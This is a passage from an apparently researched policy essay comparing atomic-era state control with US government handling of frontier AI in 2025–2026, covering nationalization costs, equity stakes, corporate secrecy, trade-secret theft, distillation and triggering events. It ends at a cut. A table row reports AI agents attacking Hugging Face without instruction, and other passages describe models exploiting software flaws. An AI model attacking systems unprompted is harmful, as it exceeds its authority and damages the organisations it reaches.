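These figures are rough. Later funding rounds will have reduced Microsoft's percentage, and AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, so a buyer in December might have paid less.

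Buying both companies would have cost about 5.5% of a year's GDP, compared with about 1% for the whole Manhattan Project. The government would then have had to keep paying for chips and data centres. Google's AI laboratory would have been even harder to buy, because officials would have had to separate it from the rest of Alphabet or buy all of Alphabet.

Still, a government that believed the country's survival was at stake could have found the money. The federal government borrows roughly $1.75 trillion in an ordinary year, and it would have received valuable shares in return. Buying a bare majority of each company would have cost about half as much as buying the whole company. Taking a copy of the weights and letting the company keep selling access to its own might have cost even less.

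The US government has bought large companies before. Patterson and Mallaby say in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, that after the 2008 financial crisis it owned about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors. It sold its last shares in them within about five years. Both companies had little choice because they needed public money to survive, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could raise money from private investors. Mallaby thinks OpenAI's finances are weaker than they look. If he is right, a failed funding round could lead the government to take a stake without seizing the company. But he also doubts that losing OpenAI would matter much, because the country has several other leading laboratories.

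### Staff and data centres

The government could have bought OpenAI's shares, but the company's researchers could still have quit. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within days. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, and Google did not renew the contract. Many AI researchers would presumably object to a federal takeover too, and those who left could easily find work at a competitor. Some are also foreign nationals who might not get a security clearance.

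A takeover of OpenAI or Anthropic also would not have secured enough computing power, because both companies rent much of theirs from larger ones. The Cairo Review notes that the laboratories depend on cloud contracts, chip purchases and energy deals, so a direct takeover would raise questions of liability, antitrust and intellectual property that nobody could settle quickly. The US government could have used the Defense Production Act to keep the rented computers running, but it would have had to pay for them.

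### Politics and the race with China

Many people around Trump believed that private companies would beat China and that government control would slow them down. In June 2026, when Trump proposed that the government take shares in AI companies, his former AI adviser David Sacks objected publicly. According to NOTUS, Sacks warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way. In his view, the United States could beat China in AI and still lose if it ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

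The companies also had direct access to the president. Fortune (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, both building advanced models, were among those who called Trump about his order on pre-release review before he postponed it in May. Sacks called him too. Companies that lobbied this hard over a voluntary review would have fought a takeover much harder. But industry influence didn't stop the export order on Anthropic's models in June.

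### Access without ownership

The best explanation is that officials could get most of what they wanted without owning the companies. The Pentagon bought models from four companies, and when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon moved its classified work to the others within months. Government testers examined new models before release. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos by early June to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

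Ownership would also have let officials decide what the laboratories trained next and remove the limits that developers train into their models. These powers would have been worth much more if only one company had been able to build a frontier model. Because several companies were competing for government business, officials had less reason to own any of them.

Even the Genesis Mission, the federal AI programme that Trump compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, relied on partnerships. He launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and told the Energy Department to train AI models for science on federal scientific data, using its national laboratories' supercomputers, and to show results on at least one scientific problem within 270 days. Two of these laboratories, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, began as Manhattan Project sites and still belong to the government, so they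 would have been an obvious home for a state AI monopoly.

Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission told the Department of Energy to work with outside companies and to write clear policies on who would own the resulting inventions and how to protect trade secrets. It did not tell the department's laboratories to build a rival to ChatGPT or take over OpenAI. By the end of 2025, 24 organisations had signed agreements to join the mission, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. That December, the department announced more than $320 million for the mission, an amount the five largest corporate spenders invest in under four hours at 2026 rates.

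The next table shows which obstacles to state control also existed when the Army took over atomic research.

| Obstacle | Situation in 1942 | Does it help to explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | The Fifth Amendment applied, but the Army mostly had to pay for land and materials | Partly, because AI companies would have cost far more |
| Limits on seizure | Congress had given Roosevelt wartime powers to requisition equipment and take land | Partly, though Congress could have granted new powers |
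| Scarce experts | Few physicists and engineers could do the work | Only a little |
| Fear of a rival | Officials feared a German bomb | No, since this fear led to a state project in 1942 |
| Industry influence | No company had a business in atomic weapons to protect | Partly |
| Access by contract | Nobody sold bombs or plutonium | Yes |

Staff shortages are a small part of the explanation, because an AI researcher who quits can do the same work elsewhere in the country, which a physicist who left the Manhattan Project could not. The belief that competition produces faster results would have made no sense in 1942, because no companies were competing to build a bomb. By 2026, several were competing to build the best AI model, and the government could compare their products before buying one.

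### The 2026 talks on federal stakes

The closest the US government came to owning part of a frontier developer was talks about shares. According to NOTUS, Altman suggested to Trump in early 2025 that the government receive shares in OpenAI. That August the government acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, using grant money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. Patterson and Mallaby cite a count of 30 federal investments in companies, worth $26.7 billion, since Trump returned to office.

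Trump publicly took up the idea for AI on 5 June 2026, the day he signed his national security memorandum. He told reporters he would soon meet "all the big" AI companies about it, and the companies learned of the meeting from his remarks. Two cabinet members had different plans for the shares (Mueller, 2026, *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. By 17 June they had not decided, the meeting had not taken place, and executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly.

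On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its shares. The government would pay nothing and hold the shares through a new public fund, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Altman wanted every leading American lab to contribute 5% too, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. His model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays the state's residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Anthropic had still not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). As far as is known, no frontier developer had given the US government any shares by early December.

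According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), a deal would probably have needed an act of Congress because the CHIPS Act money used for Intel was not meant for AI laboratories. Even the Intel stake faced a lawsuit arguing that only Congress could authorize it. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would have given such investments a legal framework. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, raised a practical problem with Mueller. Rinehart expected AI companies to pay no normal dividends for a very long time, so the public might own shares for years without getting any income.

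Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer, a one-time 50% tax that leading AI companies would pay in shares to a public fund, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Patterson and Mallaby add that the government would get voting rights and board seats. The plan would have come close to fully passing the ownership test, since half of OpenAI and Anthropic alone would have been worth about $876 billion.

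#### Shared wealth or national security?

A 5% stake in OpenAI would probably not have been a security measure. The Intel stake had a security purpose, because the United States depends on Taiwan for advanced chips and wanted a strong manufacturer at home. As Mallaby points out, the country had no such shortage of AI laboratories. Altman said he wanted the public to share in the profits from AI, and Trump spoke of companies "giving back something to the public". Neither argued that private ownership of AI threatened the nation, so the proposal was not even a securitizing move in Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's sense.

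Critics suspected other motives, which also had little to do with security. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes the plan as Trump demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. Tom's Hardware points out that the offer became public only days after the government delayed GPT-5.6. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a political move to win favour with the administration.

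A small stake also gives the state little control. The government took no board seat at Intel and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Foreign states already own parts of frontier developers on similarly passive terms. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, was a lead investor in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, and Abu Dhabi's MGX bought a stake in OpenAI in 2024. These holdings partly pass the ownership test as written, but they are very weak evidence that Singapore or Abu Dhabi treats AI like plutonium.

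A federal stake might even have weakened safety controls. Axios notes that the government would have had a financial interest in decisions about limiting the release of an OpenAI model. If a delayed release had cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% shareholder would have lost about $4.3 billion. A special share with a veto would suit a security agency better. Trump obtained such a share in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, and it lets him block some plant closures. The reports of OpenAI's offer mention no veto.

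### For and against nationalization

Adam Thierer argues against every form of state ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He groups equity stakes with outright takeovers because both rest on the idea that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He thinks officials would end up choosing which companies and technical designs to support, and that broad taxes and general regulations would deal with the risks better. The Pentagon could replace Claude only because other companies sold similar models, which supports his case for competition. His grouping of equity stakes with takeovers is less convincing, because a government with 5% of the shares and no board seat has far less power over a company than one that owns it, and possibly less than one that can issue an export order.

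The journalist Spencer Ackerman, by contrast, argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave to oligarchs. He points out that researchers who see a serious chance of human extinction keep building the technology. He also attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model that might kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. His claim that this would permit a model to kill up to 50 people is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal.

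Ackerman's distrust of the companies is a reason for outside control, but it doesn't show that the state would be a safer owner. In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks's warning about a fusion of corporate and state power also applies to state ownership, though he differs sharply from Ackerman on who should manage the risks. In September 2026 he put the responsibility for safety on the developers and said that public fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. His approach would be harder to defend after a serious accident, because the public would have only the companies' precautions to rely on.

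Staffing may also become less of an obstacle. As AI systems do more of the research, a government might need only the weights and the data centres, both of which it can seize. In *AI 2027*, AI does most of the research at the leading company by August 2027, and that month the White House draws up its plan to take other companies' data centres.

Automation would not eliminate the need for staff. A seized model would still refuse whatever its developer had trained it to refuse, and the government would need specialists to retrain it and check the results. Investors would also pay more for a company whose AI could do its own research, so the government would owe more compensation.

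## Company secrecy in place of state classification

Because the state owned no frontier laboratory, private companies held the results of AI research and decided which to publish. They became much more secretive after 2019, mainly to keep their methods from competitors. Physicists had also withheld their results in 1940, before any law required it, but they were trying to keep them from Germany.

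### How physicists censored themselves

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that uranium fission could lead to a bomb. In early 1939, weeks after the discovery became known, he and a few friends asked laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark to stop publishing on fission. Under the plan, which Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret*, physicists would still send papers to journals to prove who was first, but the journals would delay printing them, and the laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately.

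Leading American and British physicists agreed to withhold their fission results, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused. He doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual promise, and a mistaken news report had led his team to think that Americans had already announced the team's main result. On 22 April 1939 the team published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons, which made a chain reaction look possible. German scientists alerted their government, and official research soon began in Germany and Britain.

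The American government did not want to censor the physicists' papers. When Szilard raised the matter again in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin arranged this within about two months. Journal editors sent him doubtful papers, he circulated them to a small committee, and he told the editors which ones to hold back. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official 1945 account, calls the arrangement "purely voluntary". Breit promised that the papers would eventually appear with their original dates, so that the authors would get credit.

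At least two of the withheld results were very valuable. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite. Fermi thought secrecy absurd but kept the result to himself when a senior colleague asked him to. German physicists measured carbon's absorption wrongly later that year and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that reactors could make the element later named plutonium. But in June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step of Turner's process because they had not seen its connection to fission.

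Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed largely because France was falling to the German army and American physicists now felt close to war. He also needed only a few editors to cooperate.

### The magazine that printed the secret

Congress made atomic secrecy compulsory in 1946, but the government first went to court to enforce the rule against a magazine in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, without access to secret documents. He wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, and the magazine refused the government's offer to rewrite it without the restricted data. That March a federal judge barred publication, holding in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979) that the article could do the country immediate and irreparable harm.

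The magazine's lawyers answered that the article's three key ideas were already public, according to the US District Court's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The judge kept the ban in place. In September, newspapers printed much the same information from another amateur, and the government dropped the case, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. *The Progressive* published the article in November. *The H-Bomb Case* puts the ban at six months and nineteen days.

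The state was therefore able to silence a private author temporarily, but no higher court decided whether the restricted data rule is constitutional when it covers work done without government help. A government that applied the rule to AI would have to argue that question from the beginning.

### From published papers to withheld methods

AI companies used to publish freely. Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, in a public paper in 2017. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce false news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model's weights that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

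OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model was the AI industry's nearest equivalent to Breit's committee, because it was temporary and motivated by worry about public harm. It was also easy to get around. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, posted their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

By March 2023 OpenAI's reasons for secrecy had changed. Its technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware, training data, computing power and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that its researchers needed more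 approvals to publish.

Companies also keep finished models to themselves. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release anything with that ability for many months. After Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement, no general federal law required a company to tell the government about such a model. California's SB 53 does require the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally.

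### What the Transparency Index shows

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, scores companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The latest edition has 100 indicators, each worth one point (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. Two researchers independently score each company, which can then dispute the result.

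| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) |

The averages are not a reliable measure of the trend. Scores rose in 2024 largely because the researchers began to accept reports in which companies disclosed new information. For 2025 they wrote 55 new indicators, kept nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter, so some of the fall in that year's scores comes from harder questions.

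The companies' behaviour is better evidence that they had become more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) also reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late with its documents for Gemini 2.5.

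The 34 indicators on resources are the most relevant to the nuclear comparison because they include training data, computing power and methods. An AI version of restricted data would cover much of the same information. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most three of those 34 points. Some of the points they missed are for facts that no security agency would classify, such as water use and the pay of data workers. Even so, three leading American developers disclosed very little about how they built their models, although no law required them to keep it secret.

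### Secrets of the state and secrets of a company

A company protects its methods through employment contracts and trade-secret law, which differ from the atomic rules in almost every respect.

| | Restricted data under the 1946 Act | A company's trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Who must keep them | Everyone, including people who discover something on their own | Staff, partners and anyone who obtains them improperly |
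| Maximum penalty | Ten years in prison for disclosure with reason to believe it would harm the country; death if the person intended harm | Ten years for theft, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government |
| How long they last | Until the government releases them | As long as the company keeps them secret and they have value |
| Does the government know them? | Yes, because discoverers must report them | Only what the company chooses or has a duty to tell it |
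| Can staff change employers? | Yes, but they stay bound, and a new employer needs approval to share restricted data with them | Usually, but they may not take secrets with them |
| Can a rival rediscover them? | Yes, but the rival's result is secret too | Yes, and the rival may use or publish it |

California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic can't lawfully bring documents, but she brings what she has learned about which methods fail. That knowledge is hard to police, and it probably spreads faster among American companies than to China.

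The physicists who withheld papers under Breit circulated them among trusted colleagues and wanted their government to know more. AI companies, by contrast, keep their methods from one another and largely from the state. Officials can learn from voluntary testing what a finished model can do, but not necessarily how the company made it.

From 2020 to 2026, United States law did not impose nuclear-style secrecy on frontier AI. Officials classified their own cyber benchmark and could keep a model's score on it secret, but companies remained free to publish their own tests and training methods.

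### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, began copying confidential files in May 2022, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages on the hardware and software Google uses to run its AI data centres. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted the text into a notes application on his work laptop, converted it to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He continued for about a year and founded his own AI company in China.

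In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presented the case as a theft for China's benefit. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Those counts required prosecutors to prove that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as saying the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

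On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his company and four entities linked to the start-up investor MiraclePlus (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

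Under an AI version of restricted data, the espionage question would have mattered much less. Prosecutors would have needed to prove only that Ding disclosed the files with reason to believe this would help a foreign country. They would still have needed proof of disclosure, though, whereas copying the files was enough to convict him of trade-secret theft.

### Theft by states, and distillation

Stopping an intelligence service is much harder than stopping one employee. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND define five security levels by the attackers that a laboratory could probably stop:

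1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers making opportunistic attempts;
3. criminal gangs and insiders;
4. the standard operations of leading state hacking agencies;
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with perhaps 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion.

The RAND researchers thought level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the government's security agencies. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the measures were not meant to stop sophisticated state attackers. This supports Aschenbrenner's doubts about company security. But state secrecy could also fail, as it did when the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

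A rival can also use distillation to learn from a model's answers without stealing the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so each account may have looked much like an ordinary heavy user's.

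In September the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of the practice, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. Distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that it can be legitimate, but the ministry's answer doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents also provides independent evidence that Chinese developers rely on American models. It found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on those models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*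 (2026).

Trade-secret law fits distillation badly because the company has sold the answers to the customer. The company's clearest complaint is that the customer lied about who it was and broke the terms of service. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese company on its export blacklist over distillation. Anthropic relied on technical defences, such as stopping users from editing the earlier part of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. An AI company has to let customers use its model, and each answer can help a competitor. The 1946 nuclear monopoly did not have this problem because it did not sell its product to the public.

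### Powers the government did not use

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government keep a private invention secret. Defence agencies review patent applications, and if they find that disclosure would endanger national security, the patent office can withhold the patent and issue a secrecy order forbidding the inventor to disclose the invention. An order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. Inventors can claim compensation for an order but can face two years in prison for violating it. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. None is publicly known to cover a frontier AI training method, though the government rarely reveals what an order covers.

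An AI company can avoid this law by not applying for a patent. If OpenAI had kept its unpublished GPT-4 methods as trade secrets, they would never have reached a reviewer. The law is therefore most useful against inventors who want to publish.

Ordinary classification was no easier to apply. Under President Barack Obama's 2009 classification order, officials could classify only information that the government owned, produced, commissioned or controlled. A laboratory's privately funded research did not qualify unless the government first gained control of it, for example by contract. Atomic law has no such limit, and in 2001 the Energy Department used it to classify parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that Silex Systems, a private Australian company, had developed.

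Congress would have to pass a new law to extend restricted data beyond nuclear subjects to AI. It would have to settle several difficult questions:

- **The subject.** "Training methods" would cover much of computer science. A threshold based on computing power would exclude small experiments, but many useful methods start there.
- **Work already published.** The government could not recall the transformer paper or its many successors, so the law could cover only later improvements.
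- **The people.** Thousands of researchers, many of them foreign, already know the companies' methods. Each would need a background check or have to leave the field.
- **Compensation.** Companies would probably claim for the lost value of methods that they could no longer use or license freely.
- **Free speech.** In the *Progressive* case, the judge found a risk of immediate and irreparable harm from a bomb design. A paper on cheaper training would rarely pose so direct a danger.

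### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the strongest evidence that secrecy around frontier AI does not work for long. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. In October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity, the ability that worried American officials most.

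Raschka's figure understates the lead of the American laboratories because it leaves out models they have not released. If a company uses a new model internally for seven months before selling it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, a three-month gap between public models becomes a ten-month gap. That is still shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic bomb tests, even though spies helped the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union also did not make its bomb design public.

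Anyone can download DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, but the companies scored only 32 and 26 on the Transparency Index because they disclosed little about their training data. For most purposes this hardly matters, since someone who wants to use a model for a cyberattack needs the weights but doesn't need to know how it was trained.

Supporters of stricter secrecy could answer that the gap is small only because Chinese companies copy. If so, blocking distillation might widen it without any new secrecy law. EconoTimes notes that the American disclosures do not measure how much Chinese developers gained from distillation. Computing power also seems to matter. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take a year or more if it loses all access to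 computing power abroad. The government could therefore slow the best open-weight developer by denying it chips, even if it could not keep the methods secret.

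## Whether control waits for a dramatic event

The US government never asked Congress for AI versions of the atomic secrecy and ownership laws. One explanation is that a government takes exceptional powers over a technology only after a *demonstration event*, a public event that proves the technology's destructive power beyond dispute. On this view, Hiroshima was that event for nuclear technology, and AI has not had one. Aschenbrenner similarly predicted that a few frightening demonstrations would help push the US government into a state AI project.

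### Two bombs, a Soviet test and a satellite

The atomic record fits this explanation only in part. Roosevelt first approved the bomb project in January 1942, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did not produce the first nuclear chain reaction until that December. The Army exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity. By then it had taken over the research, hidden it from Congress and spent most of the money. It hid the test too, telling the press that an ammunition store had blown up. State ownership and secrecy therefore came before the first explosion, because officials trusted the physicists' calculations and feared a German bomb. A defender of the Hiroshima explanation could answer that Japan had just attacked Pearl Harbor when Roosevelt approved the project, and that he had wartime powers most presidents lack.

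Hiroshima mattered more for legislation. Truman announced the bomb 16 hours after it fell on 6 August 1945. He asked Congress for a law 58 days after the bombing and signed the Atomic Energy Act after 360 days. But War Department lawyers had already drafted a bill in July, and Congress tightened the secrecy rules partly because of the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada.

The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion, scientists worked out where it had come from, and Truman told the public on 23 September. Americans had not seen the explosion and had to trust the experts. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead 130 days after his announcement, though he said in 1953 that he was not convinced the Russians had a working bomb. The test led to more weapons rather than tighter control of industry,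 because the 1946 Act had left little for the state to take over.

Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched on 4 October 1957, harmed nobody, but it suggested that Soviet rockets could soon reach American cities. The Pentagon set up a new agency for advanced research 126 days after the launch, and the law creating NASA followed after 298 days. Sputnik also helped loosen nuclear secrecy. Three weeks after the launch, Eisenhower promised Britain that he would ask Congress to let the two countries share weapons information again, and Congress had changed the law by the following July. A frightening event can lead a government to relax its controls if officials conclude that their country is falling behind.

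### Focusing events

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied why some earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear power accidents change policy and others do not. He calls an event potentially *focusing* if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, affects a definable place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. An event can meet this definition even if nobody dies.

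John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely independently. In his account, policy changes during brief periods when the three come together, which he called policy windows. Advocates keep proposals ready and attach them to whatever problem has people's attention, as the War Department did with its draft bill.

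These theories help explain why diffuse or deniable harm persuades fewer people. If hackers steal a little from thousands of companies, no single group has a strong reason to demand a law, and many victims keep quiet. If the cause is uncertain, opponents of regulation can blame something else. For example, AI's role in the strike on the Iranian school in Minab is still disputed, and the strike has led to no known new limits on AI developers.

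### Four events in AI

| Event | What it showed | Whom it persuaded | What followed, and after how many days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Anyone could use a fluent, general-purpose chatbot | The public, legislators and many researchers | Companies' promise to test models (233); Biden's reporting duty (334) |
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | A Chinese company could come close to OpenAI's best public model and give the weights away | Investors and Trump | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 (79) |
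| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | A model could find and exploit serious software flaws on its own | Financial regulators, banks and White House officials | Bank meeting (same day); new testing agreements (28); order on pre-release review (56); export order (66) |
| Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 | AI agents could attack a real company without anyone telling them to | Members of Congress from both parties and state officials | Two House bills (2); companies' safety accord (70); California's lawsuit (118) |

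These intervals do not prove that one event caused another. Officials had been discussing limits on the H20 since Biden's presidency, for example, so DeepSeek's success may only have strengthened a case they were already making.

DeepSeek R1 affected American policy much as Sputnik had. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. R1 came out on the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's reporting requirement, so it did not cause that decision. It did give people who wanted fewer rules an argument for moving quickly.

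### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. It let about 50 organisations use the model to search their own software for flaws, and by June they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in making its product sound powerful, but it was giving up sales, and the owner of a program can check whether a reported flaw is real.

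The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the testers could not say whether Mythos could break into a well-protected one.

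Financial officials reacted before those results were out. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of major banks to warn them, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Canada's central bank met with Canadian lenders three days later. The White House then stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos to more companies, according to press reports cited in Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). This was an informal permission requirement, imposed before Trump had signed any order on the subject.

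Officials seem to have responded as much to Anthropic's announcement that its model was dangerous as to what the model could do. Kahn points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good at hacking as Anthropic's model, but the government did not scrutinise the expansion of OpenAI's access programme in the same way.

Trump's June order on pre-release review followed within two months. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) says that Mythos partly inspired an earlier draft. As far as is known, the model had harmed nobody by then. This suggests that a dangerous ability can lead to partial control without a disaster, as long as experts can verify the ability.

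### Other explanations for the change in policy

Some of the change may have started before Mythos came out. Klare reports that an AI safety campaigner told The New York Times in February, two months before Mythos, that the political winds had shifted. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that, according to a source, a federal testing framework was being developed before Mythos came out. But that framework was for AI that government bodies use, so it does not explain why the White House became interested in testing commercial models before release.

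Klare also lists the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic among the causes. The dispute clearly influenced Trump's memorandum on military AI, but it explains the testing order less well. People familiar with the bank meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the concern was about the financial system, separate from the administration's quarrels with Anthropic. By early May, according to Axios, the White House was working on guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation and use Anthropic's new models. The dispute may have made officials quicker to impose the export order against Anthropic in June.

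Rivalry with China had been constant for years, so it cannot explain the timing by itself. It was also a reason both to delay and to act. Trump cited America's lead over China when he postponed the testing order in May, but fear that China would soon have a model comparable to Mythos made stronger cyber defences more urgent.

Trump had an electoral reason to act before the November midterms. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter asking for mandatory testing and approval. But if voters had been the main influence, Trump would probably have signed something stricter. David Sacks kept the review voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory, according to Axios'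 *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

Mythos therefore best explains when the policy changed, while rivalry with China and pressure from industry help explain why the order was so mild.

The chip controls are harder to reconcile with the idea that governments wait for a dramatic event before they act. Officials published them 54 days before ChatGPT came out. Like Roosevelt in 1942, they acted on a forecast, in this case of what China's military would do with advanced computers, and they did not need a new law. But the chip rules did not restrict what American companies could build or release at home. A president may need a dramatic event to justify restricting domestic companies, and Congress may need one to pass a law.

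### The break-in at Hugging Face

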